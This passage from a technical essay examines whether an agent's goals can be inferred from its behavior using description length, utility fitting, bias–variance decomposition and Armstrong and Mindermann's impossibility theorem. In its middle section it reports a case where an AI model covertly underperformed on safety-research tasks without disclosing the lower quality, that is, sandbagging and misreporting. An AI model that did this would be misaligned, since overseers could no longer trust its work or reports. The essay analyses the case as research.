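As the language models grew, this description predicted their choices better. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Consistent preferences also take fewer bits to record, because listing the preference for each of the 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while a full ranking takes about 3,770.

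But a consistent ranking may not reflect concern for the outcomes. If a program always picks the longer text, its choices never form a cycle, and that rule predicts them perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in other languages, with different wordings and option labels, with typing errors, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated, which makes a simple surface rule less plausible. The researchers could also recover the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

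The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick, and they average over both orders. Averaging improves the fit, but it also treats a predictable pattern as noise. Each answer in the $3,000 case is then modeled as a coin flip and takes 1 bit to encode. If the planner includes the rule "answer A when the options are close", those answers take almost no bits.

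The same answers would fit a weak preference for the car combined with a stronger bias toward the letter A. Averaging would treat this weak preference as indifference, and a forced choice makes the two hard to tell apart. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would help, because an indifferent model could choose it instead of defaulting to a letter.

Some striking results are exchange rates. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that such a model may deny favoring any country if asked directly. They fit a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives for each country, then find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves are equal. Where the curve is shallow, a small difference in utility produces a large change in the exchange rate, so "ten for one" can make a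 real but modest preference sound much stronger than it is. For example, if doubling the number of lives adds only 0.1 to the utility, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility difference of 0.33. If the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would then favor the Japanese lives 63% of the time when the numbers are equal.

GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later follow a hyperbolic curve. This pattern could be counted as part of the goal or as a deviation from it. We treated hyperbolic discounting as a bias in the office worker's planner, while Mazeika and colleagues treat it as part of the model's values.

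Free-form questions are a better test of whether a fitted utility describes a goal, because they require a different kind of behavior. When the researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities carry over to other questions but leave many answers unexplained. These answers are also still about imagined situations, in which the model doesn't have to give anything up to get what it names.

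### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from a target, such as the right answer to a question, and divide an AI model's failures into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent deviation from the target, and variance is how much results differ between repeated attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error, and it ranges from 0, when every failure is consistent, to 1. The target stands in for the intended goal, while bias corresponds to structure in the deviations and variance to residual noise.

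In their coding test, the error is the average squared difference between a program's test results (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure) and a perfect score. If a single test passes with probability p, the bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. Suppose two AI models each attempt ten tests 30 times and fail 30% of the time. One always fails the same three tests, so its incoherence is 0, and naming those tests records its results in about 10 bits. The other fails each test at random 30% of the time, so its incoherence is 0.7, and recording its results takes about 264 bits.

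Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers predict that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

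That prediction requires a closer link between bias and goals than the measurement provides. A model may always fail the same three tests only because it lacks information about how one software library works. Results may also vary because a model pursues a steady unwanted aim by a different route each time. A code that describes only the results would then miss a regularity that a description of the aim could capture.

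Errors counted as variance can also follow a simple rule. For the science and general knowledge questions, each sample came with a different random set of worked examples. If a certain kind of example always led to a wrong answer, the failures would be fully predictable from the prompt, but they would still count as variance.

The result also depends on the target, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge: "bias is only defined relative to a target". Suppose a model answers B 90% of the time. By the squared-error measure, its incoherence is 0.1 if the right answer is A and 0.9 if it is B, although its behavior is the same. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, even though consistent failures have become much smaller.

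### When failures depend on the framing

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case where the framing of a task predicts failure. On matched coding tasks, the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research (making AI more capable). The model did not report that its work was worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

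If the difference is stable, these failures are compressible. Suppose there are 1,000 independent items under each framing. Using two completion rates instead of one saves about 11.6 bits, but encoding the second rate takes 4.8 bits, so the record gets about 7 bits shorter. The second rate starts to shorten the record overall at about 350 items per framing. It shortens the list of results by only about 1%, because most items fail under either framing. Yet the safety framing reduces the number of completed items by more than a third, so a deviation can matter a great deal even if encoding it saves few bits.

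A shorter record shows that the framing matters, but a preference is only one possible reason. The goal might include avoiding certain kinds of work. The planner might include a learned habit of hesitating at certain words, or doubts about the task might take effort away from solving it. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause.

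Changing the wording of the request and the purpose of the work separately would help tell a habit from a preference. If the completion rate changes with the word "safety" even when the work serves another purpose, a habit tied to wording is the simpler explanation. A preference becomes more plausible if the rate depends on what the work is for, however the request is phrased. The evidence for a preference would be stronger if the model found another way to avoid the work when one was blocked, or gave up something else it usually pursues in order to avoid the work. The same preference should also predict which tasks the model picks when it can choose freely, and whether it declines openly when refusing carries no penalty.

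Even strong evidence of a preference would not settle whether people should want the model to act on it. OpenAI notes that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Refusing counts as an error if the target is to complete every item, but if the target is to either do the work or openly decline it, refusing is acceptable and the error is the concealment.

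## Why do the shortest codes include trivial goals?

More data can show whether a pattern in behavior is real, but often leaves open whether the pattern belongs to the goal or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann study the extreme case, in which the observer already knows everything that behavior could ever reveal. Their observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, and how each action changes the world. The policy is deterministic, so there are no random slips to explain. The observer only has to find a planner p and a reward function R that satisfy

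p(R) = π

where π is the policy. A pair that does this is compatible with the policy.

We can simplify the office worker until her whole policy fits in three lines. She faces three situations, and in each she goes for either the café or doughnuts. She always chooses the café when she leaves the office, doughnuts when she is at the door of the doughnut shop, and the café when she leaves the library. The intended pair, the one we hope to recover, combines a preference for the café with impatience.

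### Any goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the policy whatever the reward is. The office worker could want the café, doughnuts, or no lunch at all, and with a suitable planner she would still eat doughnuts whenever she reached the shop door.

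Counting the planners shows how little the policy reveals about the reward. If each choice in each situation has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 64 reward functions and 8 policies, and so 8^64 possible planners. For any reward function, exactly one planner in eight produces her policy. Seeing her policy therefore doesn't change the odds between rewards for an observer who gives every planner equal weight.

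This ambiguity, unlike the one potential shaping causes, remains no matter how many environments the observer sees, because a planner that ignores the reward can return the right policy in all of them.

Even an agent's program may not determine what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button. If the outsider presses the switch again, the agent goes back to the first button. Three accounts fit this program exactly: the agent wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to stop, it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants.

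### What a wrong goal could cost

Suppose a helper wants to act on the worker's behalf without knowing her goal. The helper's regret under a reward R is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the helper follows, both measured by R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

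Here π is the helper's policy and π′ ranges over all policies. For any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible regret.

Everitt and colleagues proved this for robots whose reward sensors may be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits the sensor. If sensors can fail in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false or the readings everywhere else are.

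The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the helper's policy earns G. The helper's regret is then M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

In the office worker example, suppose the helper makes each of the three choices once, with rewards between −1 and 1. It can lose at most 2 per choice, or 6 in all. A helper that always picks the café loses all 6 if the true reward is 1 for doughnuts and −1 for the café. Every fixed set of choices has some reward under which it loses all 6. A helper that tosses a coin at each choice loses at most 3 on average, half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which earns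 a reward. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

These are worst cases over all reward functions, including many that nobody would attribute to an office worker. Researchers usually avoid such results by favoring simple hypotheses, as minimum description length does. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, considered its main contribution to be the argument that simplicity does not help here, and thought the regret bound added little to the earlier theorem.

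### Three trivial pairs

That argument starts from three degenerate pairs, which anyone can build from the policy without learning anything about the agent.

The indifferent pair assigns a reward of 0 to everything, so the worker has no preferences. Its planner ignores the reward and returns the policy, which means all the information is in the planner.

The greedy pair puts all the information about the policy in the goal. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair describes the worker as perfectly rational and wanting to act exactly as she does.

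The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of every reward in R_π and uses a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this pair, the worker dislikes everything she does.

| Situation | Her choice | Indifferent: café / doughnuts | Greedy: café / doughnuts | Anti-greedy: café / doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | Café | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| At the shop door | Doughnuts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
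| Leaving the library | Café | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

In each row, the choice she actually makes has the highest reward in the greedy column and the lowest in the anti-greedy column. All three pairs therefore predict her lunches perfectly, but a helper would act differently depending on which one they believed. A helper who believed the greedy pair would take her into the doughnut shop whenever she passed it. One who believed the anti-greedy pair would reverse all three choices, and one who believed the indifferent pair would have no reason to prefer any lunch to another.

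None of the pairs contains anything like impatience. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs she never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every choice is a mistake of the same size.

An observer who assumes too little about an agent that is still learning can also end up with a reward much like R_π. In one case, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks toward zero. The observer can then work out which action the agent prefers in each state, but in general can't infer anything else about its preferences.

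### Why trivial goals take so few bits

A program for R_π can contain a program for the policy. Given a situation and an action, it runs that program and returns 1 if the policy picks the same action. R_π therefore takes only as many bits as the shortest program for the policy, plus a short wrapper, even though a table of its values would be long for any agent that faces many situations. The indifferent planner needs an even simpler wrapper, which discards the reward and runs the policy.

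No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because anyone who has the pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This follows from a general rule that Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves for every computable operation f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + constant

One way to describe f(x) is to give the shortest program for x along with instructions to apply f to its output. The instructions have the same length for every x.

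Say that applying a planner to a reward takes a bits of instructions, and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair takes b bits. Then for every compatible pair (p, R),

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This also holds when (p, R) is the shortest compatible pair, so each degenerate pair is within a + b bits of the minimum. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits, a is 20 and b is 30. Every compatible pair then takes at least 9,980 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 10,030. So no description of the agent's goal and biases can be more than 50 bits shorter than the indifferent pair, which describes the agent as wanting nothing.

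The same reasoning applies when the policy comes from a simple goal. For a walker that always takes the shortest route to red, the marker and the route-finding rule take 32 bits. The greedy pair's trivial goal is also short because its reward program can contain those 32 bits, which describe the real goal and planner, and reward whatever a shortest-route planner heading for red would do. The 50 bits of extra instructions bring the greedy pair's total to 82 bits.

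### What makes a language reasonable

The constants a and b can be enormous in a language designed to favor the intended pair, for example one that gives it a one-bit name and every other pair a million-bit one. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if none of the following operations can lengthen any pair's description by more than c bits: those that turn any compatible pair into the three degenerate ones, and the one that reverses the signs of both planner and reward. They also count a pair as one of the simplest if it is within c bits of the minimum. They then prove that in a c-reasonable language the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs.

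The theorem depends heavily on the definition of "c-reasonable". By Shen's rule, every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, so the term means little until we know how large c is. Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure and leave it to intuition whether c is low enough. They expect c to be small because each operation is easy to program. In most ordinary languages, for example, picking the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

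The NeurIPS reviewer, commenting on a draft with a slightly different proof, objected that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs counted as simplest grows exponentially with it. The coding theorem, proved in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), bounds this growth by limiting how many short programs can have the same output. Every compatible pair yields a program for the policy, so at most 2^c pairs, up to a constant factor, can be within c bits of the minimum.

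The actual number can come close to that limit. The indifferent planner works with any reward, so we can replace the zero reward with nearly any reward function that takes up to c bits to describe. If c is 50, this gives perhaps trillions of pairs. In some the worker wants the café and in others she wants doughnuts, but the planner always ignores what she wants. So when c is large, being among the simplest pairs does little to single out a pair.

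The theorem also doesn't show that the degenerate pairs are the shortest. For the walker, the marker and route planner take 32 bits, 50 fewer than the greedy pair, so an observer who chose the shortest pair would choose the right goal. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the intended pair is much longer than the minimum, but this is a conjecture separate from the theorem.

The theorem also concerns Kolmogorov complexity, which allows any program as a description. In an editor's note to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah notes that the proof does not clearly extend to other ways of penalizing complicated models, though he finds it suggestive. For example, the code that offers only four markers as goals cannot express R_π, so the greedy pair cannot have the shortest description. But the observer excluded the trivial goal by choosing that code, before counting any bits.

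Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting computation time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain if the planner can read the reward's program, find the policy inside it and run that policy once instead of testing every action.

### A goal and its opposite

Even if an observer could exclude all three degenerate pairs, the intended pair would still have a rival with the opposite goal. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. If we reverse the reward as well, the two changes cancel:

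(−p)(−R) = p(R)

In the earlier example, the café was worth 15 to the office worker and the doughnuts 10, and her impatience made her give in to the doughnuts at the shop door. In the reversed pair, the café is worth −15 and the doughnuts −10. Her planner flips the signs and then plans impatiently, so she eats the same lunches. In this version, she likes the café least and keeps setting out for it because she plans against her own interests. A helper who believed this would steer her away from the café.

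The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. Reversing it again gives back the original, so in a c-reasonable language the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

That is slightly too strong for an observer who counts every bit. If the minus signs take 10 bits, the original pair is 10 bits shorter, and an observer who treats codelengths as probabilities favors it by about 1,000 to 1. But this difference depends on the language. If the language has a short word for a planner that seeks the lowest reward and needs extra bits to describe one that seeks the highest, the reversed pair may be shorter. Observing more lunches can't change the difference in either case, because the two pairs predict the same action in every situation.

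Because of this problem, Shah and colleagues had to add an assumption about the agent or its rewards when they trained a network to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions like this, which cannot be inferred from behavior alone.

### When everything counts as an error

In the master formula, the indifferent pair encodes all of the agent's behavior in the planner, while the greedy pair encodes it all in the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider encoding it all in the third term, the residual errors, because their pairs leave no errors to list.

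We can encode a policy with a trivial goal by setting every reward to 0 and using a planner that picks each action with equal probability. The list of residual errors then has to specify every action, as the plain list of moves does. For a policy that covers n situations with A actions in each, the list takes n log2 A bits. The office worker's three choices take only 3 bits, fewer than are needed to state almost any goal.

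The table compares the options for larger policies. The first two columns of figures are for a walker that takes the shortest route to red, with one best move in each cell. The last column is for a policy that someone made by picking a move at random for each cell and then keeping it. We again allow 50 bits to turn a marker and route planner into a degenerate pair, 30 bits to turn a policy into one, and 10 bits for minus signs. (We leave out the few bits needed to state the zero reward and the random planner.)

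| Description | Red, 15-by-15 grid | Red, 100-by-100 grid | Random policy, 15-by-15 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and route planner | 32 | 32 | – |
| Everything in the planner (indifferent) | 82 | 82 | 480 |
| Everything in the goal (greedy) | 82 | 82 | 480 |
| Everything in the goal, signs reversed (anti-greedy) | 92 | 92 | 490 |
| Everything in the residual errors | 450 | 20,000 | 450 |

For the random policy, listing everything as an error is about as short as any other description. The same is true of most policies, because no code can shorten even 1% of them by more than 7 bits. Nearly all policies on the small grid therefore need at least 443 bits, however we divide the information among the goal, planner and errors. These policies have almost no regularity for a goal or planner to capture.

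For the walker that heads for red, the list is far longer than the other descriptions, and the gap grows with the grid.

Under the degenerate pairs, real errors can also count as intended moves. In the 1,000-step walk, the shortest record so far used the goal "red, out of the sun" and listed 20 errors, which takes about 262 bits with the route-finding rule. A reward function can depend on the whole history of moves, so the greedy pair can put this entire record into its reward for about 312 bits. All 20 errors then count as intended. Listing every move as an error would take 2,000 bits.

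The residual list does much worse because its code is more restricted. The goal and the planner can be any program, so either can contain the shortest program for the behavior. With a random planner, each move in the residual list takes 2 bits, even if the moves follow an obvious pattern. If the sender could compress the list with any program, the random-planner description would also come within a constant of the minimum.

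In the theory that uses finite sets as models of strings, the random planner resembles the set of all strings of a given length. The degenerate pairs resemble the set that contains only the string itself. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes this second set as overfitting, even though it gives a total code length as short as any other.

Kolmogorov's method avoids the overfitted set by choosing the smallest model that still gives a shortest total. For the 1,000-step walk, this would move the 20 errors from the greedy reward back to the residual list. But the reward could still be "do whatever a shortest-route planner heading for red and keeping out of the sun would do". This trivial goal remains possible because it is entirely in the model, and the method separates the model from the noise but gives no rule for dividing the model into a goal and a planner.

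## Is the goal people would recognize really longer to describe?

Degenerate pairs mislead an observer who looks for the shortest description only when the intended pair takes noticeably longer to describe. The intended pair was shorter for the walker heading for red, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue informally in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that it is longer for people. They offer this as a conjecture in the final version.

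In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite the result without mentioning this step, and write that it is "not possible to infer preferences from our behavior alone". That is correct for an observer who gives every planner equal weight, but for one who prefers short descriptions, it depends mostly on whether the conjecture is true.

### Three arguments and a reply

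The first argument for the conjecture is that human biases are very detailed. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of them, and a reasonable planner would have to include how each one works, while the degenerate planners include none.

Judgments about rationality depend on human standards. We call it a bias when an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, but a preference when a better taste does. The difference seems obvious because people are practiced at inferring what others think and want, but nobody knows how to program that skill.

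The third is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple account of human preferences and errors and have not found one.

In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complicated. Human behavior is complicated too, so the intended pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. He called this possibility the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. If it is true, the shortest program for the policy is the intended pair plus an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. Each degenerate pair must then contain that program, so it is slightly longer than the intended pair.

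For the 10,000-bit policy from the last section, the intended pair would then take 9,980 bits and the indifferent pair 10,030. This 50-bit difference favors the intended pair by odds of about a quadrillion to one.

Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis himself. He claimed only that the three arguments fail to rule it out. He seems to be right, because the conjecture compares two lengths and the arguments mostly concern one of them.

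### Would the same reasoning defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also objected that if this reasoning showed that simplicity cannot identify people's preferences, it would show that simplicity cannot identify the laws of physics either. Physicists describe the history of the universe, E, by initial conditions C and laws L, with L(C) = E. This split also has trivial versions, in which either the initial conditions are empty and the laws list everything that happens, or the initial conditions are the whole history and the laws do nothing. Either version can contain the shortest program for E, so both are close to the minimum length. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them.

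Rohin Shah answered that we can predict events, or behavior, without any split, because any short program that outputs them is enough. We need the split for counterfactual questions, such as Kokotajlo's example of whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the laws are just a list of what happened, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the answer is always no. Shah accepted that a search by length alone might fail this way for physics too. But he expected physics to have simple laws that hold whatever the starting point, and said he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximize.

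We also have far more evidence about the split in physics. The same laws apply at every moment, so a single history shows them acting on a huge number of different states. A person's policy shows the planner acting on only one reward, that person's own. To see what the planner does with another reward, we would have to change what the person wants.

A wrong choice between equivalent theories also matters less in physics than in inferring preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could safely use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, yet a helper who acts on the wrong one may do great harm.

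The analogy therefore exposes a gap in the three arguments without giving us much reason to think that the hypothesis is true of people.

### Does the bias function add length?

Armstrong's best answer to Kokotajlo concerns what else we can compute from a planner–reward pair. Besides the policy, a pair determines how far each action falls short of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this with a bias function:

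B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a)

Here π(s) is the action the agent takes in situation s, and the maximum runs over all actions a. If the café is worth 15 to the office worker and doughnuts 10, the pairs from the last section give these values:

| Pair | Leaving the office | At the shop door | Leaving the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
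| Anti-greedy | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Intended, signs reversed | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The function is constant for all three degenerate pairs. For a real person and a reasonable pair, it would vary from situation to situation in a complicated way. (It is a rough measure of bias, since it compares only immediate rewards. Someone who sensibly goes to the dentist would score badly.)

Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate picture. If both files are as small as possible and the two pictures are at least partly independent, the second file must be larger. Similarly, a pair that yields both the policy and an intricate bias function should be longer than one that yields the policy and a constant.

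Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute. If the second picture is just the first one upside down, the second file needs only a few extra bits. So we have to ask whether K(π, B), the length of the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the bias function, exceeds K(π) by more than a constant. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for splitting such a length:

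K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π*) + O(1)

Here π* is the shortest program for the policy, and O(1) is an error of at most a constant. The difference between the two lengths is therefore the number of bits needed to compute the bias function from π*. π* can help more than the policy itself because, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes, the shortest program for an object contains more information than the object. For example, we can measure the program's length directly, but no general method can compute that length from the object.

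A bias function can look very complicated and still add almost nothing to the length of the description. Suppose a walker on a 100-by-100 grid looks only three cells ahead and makes a wrong move in 800 of the 10,000 cells. Listing those cells takes about 4,030 bits. But the walker's policy may have a 40-bit program made up of a marker, a route-finding rule and a limit on how far to look. Anyone with that program can find the wrong moves by running it again without the limit and comparing the results, and the instructions for doing this might take 20 bits. The Occam sufficiency hypothesis is true of this walker because we built it from a goal and a planner.

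### Testing the three arguments

The number of human biases matters less to K(B | π*) than it seems, because any program for the policy must already reproduce their effects on behavior. The program may lack only the labels that classify each regularity as a bias or a preference. With 300 regularities and no rule for sorting them, the labels would take 300 bits. If computing the policy and the labels from a pair takes 30 bits of instructions, the intended pair would take at least 10,270 bits, compared with at most 10,030 for the indifferent pair. That difference would be enough for the conjecture, but a short rule that sorted all 300 regularities would remove most of it.

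The second argument concerns those labels, which really do add length if the line between bias and preference reflects human standards that are not easy to recover from π*. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates this with a chocolate auction where bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. A bidder offers €10 more for milk chocolate than for dark, and for both kinds bids €10 higher after hearing the number 60 and €10 lower after hearing 0. The numbers' effect could be a bias or a taste for naming nearby prices. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate, or may prefer dark but respond to the announcer calling milk "sweet" and dark "sour", and that response could also be either a bias or a genuine pleasure. Combining the two explanations for the numbers with the three for the chocolate gives six pairs with the same policy, and choosing one of them takes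 about 2.6 bits.

At least one of the six pairs must be 2.6 bits longer than the policy, but it need not be the right one, because any particular pair can have a short description. Shah made a related argument that if N pairs have similar lengths, the right one has only about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. That would follow if length were unrelated to being right. Kokotajlo answered that many rivals consist of a better account with something added, so a search by length would reach the better account first.

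Experiments can rule out some of the six. If the bidder chooses the number that the announcer mentions, someone who enjoys naming prices close to it would choose 0, so that they could enjoy making a low bid. Someone who knows about the bias might choose the amount they would have bid anyway, which cancels its effect. To describe this second bidder as perfectly rational, an observer would have to add another taste. *Toy model* objects that this looks contrived only because we already assume a good deal about how people treat money and irrelevant numbers. But each added taste takes bits to describe, so such experiments count against a rational account built up one taste at a time, though not against the greedy pair, which rewards whatever the policy does.

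The third argument, from failed searches, is the weakest. Hu points out that we can show an object is simple by giving a short program for it, but in general we can't prove that no shorter one exists. Armstrong replied that if there were a simple way to get the bias function from the policy, someone should have found it by now, so the failure to find one is evidence against it. But a short method can take an extremely long time to run. If the intended pair is at most c bits longer than π*, one can find it from π* by running every program up to that length and listing the compatible pairs they print. There are at most about 2^c of these, so roughly c more bits pick out the right one. Nobody could carry out this search, so the failure to find a quick formula is little evidence about whether a short description exists.

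The formal version of the bias argument still has this gap. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the bias function adds more than 5C bits to the policy, where C is an upper bound on all the constants in the proof. If C is 50, the bias function must add more than 250 bits. A NeurIPS reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing. They acknowledge that a simple route from the policy to the bias function would undermine the assumption.

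### Can people report their own mistakes?

People often say where they went wrong. Someone in the same discussion proposed that a pair of goal and deviations must fit remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". A pair in which the speaker wants nothing, or never errs, seems to conflict with that remark.

Armstrong replied that speaking is an action like any other, so the observer must first decide whether the speaker is sincere and what the words refer to. The full policy already includes everything a person would say, so the degenerate pairs predict every word. Under the greedy pair, the person wants to watch television and also wants to say that exercising would be more rational.

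Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a contestant in a spelling bee who misspells "normative", calls himself an idiot and blushes. If we assume that embarrassment is evidence about the reward, we can conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. His behavior alone doesn't justify that assumption. But once we make it, simplicity becomes useful, because an explanation that gives most embarrassing incidents a similar meaning is simpler than one that gives each its own.

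Self-reports also limit how much longer the intended pair can be. The policy π* includes what people would say about their mistakes, so anyone with π* can recover those answers. Getting the bias function from them requires instructions for asking the right questions and interpreting the answers. Armstrong has suggested that an AI that already understands human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. If complete instructions took 500 bits and led to the intended pair, that pair would be at most about 500 bits longer than the policy, however many biases people have. It could still be longer than the degenerate pairs, which need only about 30 extra bits. The instructions would also have to start from raw sights and sounds, and nobody knows how long that would make them.

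### What would settle the question?

Someone could support Kokotajlo's hypothesis by presenting a planner and reward that generate human behavior as briefly as any program we know. The conjecture is harder to support, because it requires showing that there is no short way to obtain the bias function. A more practical test would fix a code and compare two models of the same people, one that predicts their choices and another that also marks their mistakes. We could then extend both models from food to money, exercise and work. If the second model's extra length stayed about the same, a single rule would be separating biases from preferences everywhere, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires. If each new kind of choice needed its own labels, that would favor the conjecture, at least for that code.

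If the brain stores values separately from the machinery that plans, the shortest program for behavior may contain the same division. Kokotajlo doubted this and expected the shortest program to have many parts, with people disagreeing about which ones are goals. Labeling those parts would then take extra bits, though perhaps not many.

Excluding the three degenerate pairs by hand would not be enough. Armstrong thought two bits of information could rule them out, but that slightly less trivial pairs would take their place. A goal that is almost right can also be dangerous. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railroad switches and agrees with people about the value of three of the four possible settings. It gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so a crash becomes more certain as the AI gets better at pursuing its goal.

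### The opposite goal

Even if Kokotajlo is right that the intended pair is shorter than every degenerate pair, reversing the signs of its planner and reward gives another pair of nearly the same length. The bias function can't rule out this reversed pair, because the reversed pair's bias function is also intricate, as the last row of the table shows for the office worker.

Kokotajlo objected that any theory has a bizarre twin in which two changes cancel out, so if such twins ruled out using simplicity to choose between theories here, they would rule it out everywhere. But the twin is harmless in physics, while a helper who believed the reversed pair would work against everything the person wants. The reversed pair is also harder to dismiss than a degenerate one, because whether it is shorter than its opposite depends on the language used to describe them.

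Opposite goals can also fit the same choice without any contrived planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. For this hand the two goals are exact opposites, and she is rational under both. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would tell us which goal she has. If the two accounts instead differed by an exact reversal of both planner and reward, they would agree about that hand too.

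## Can the accounting be changed so that trivial goals lose?

Even if the goal people would recognize gives the shortest description of someone's behavior, it can win only by a little. "The best policy for this goal" is itself a program for the behavior, so for any goal U,

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(planner) + constant

A walker always takes the shortest route to the red marker, on a map that sender and receiver share. Naming the marker takes 2 bits, the route-finding rule takes 30, and the instructions for applying the rule to the marker take 20, so a 52-bit program can describe the policy. Even if sender and receiver also share the planner, naming the goal saves at most 50 bits compared with the shortest direct description, whatever the size of the grid. The earlier savings of thousands of bits came from comparing the goal with a plain list of moves.

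To make trivial goals lose, researchers have therefore changed what the observer counts. A good method should exclude the empty goal, which values everything equally, as in the indifferent pair; the bespoke goal, which rewards exactly what the agent does, as in the greedy pair; and the negated goal, which reverses whatever the agent wants.

### Counting what a goal leaves open

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* starts from the common remark that people are "adaptation executors", running a collection of evolved habits, rather than utility optimizers. Any set of habits is optimal for some tailor-made goal, so the essay distinguishes the two by description length, counting an agent as having a purpose to the extent that its goal takes fewer bits to describe than its behavior.

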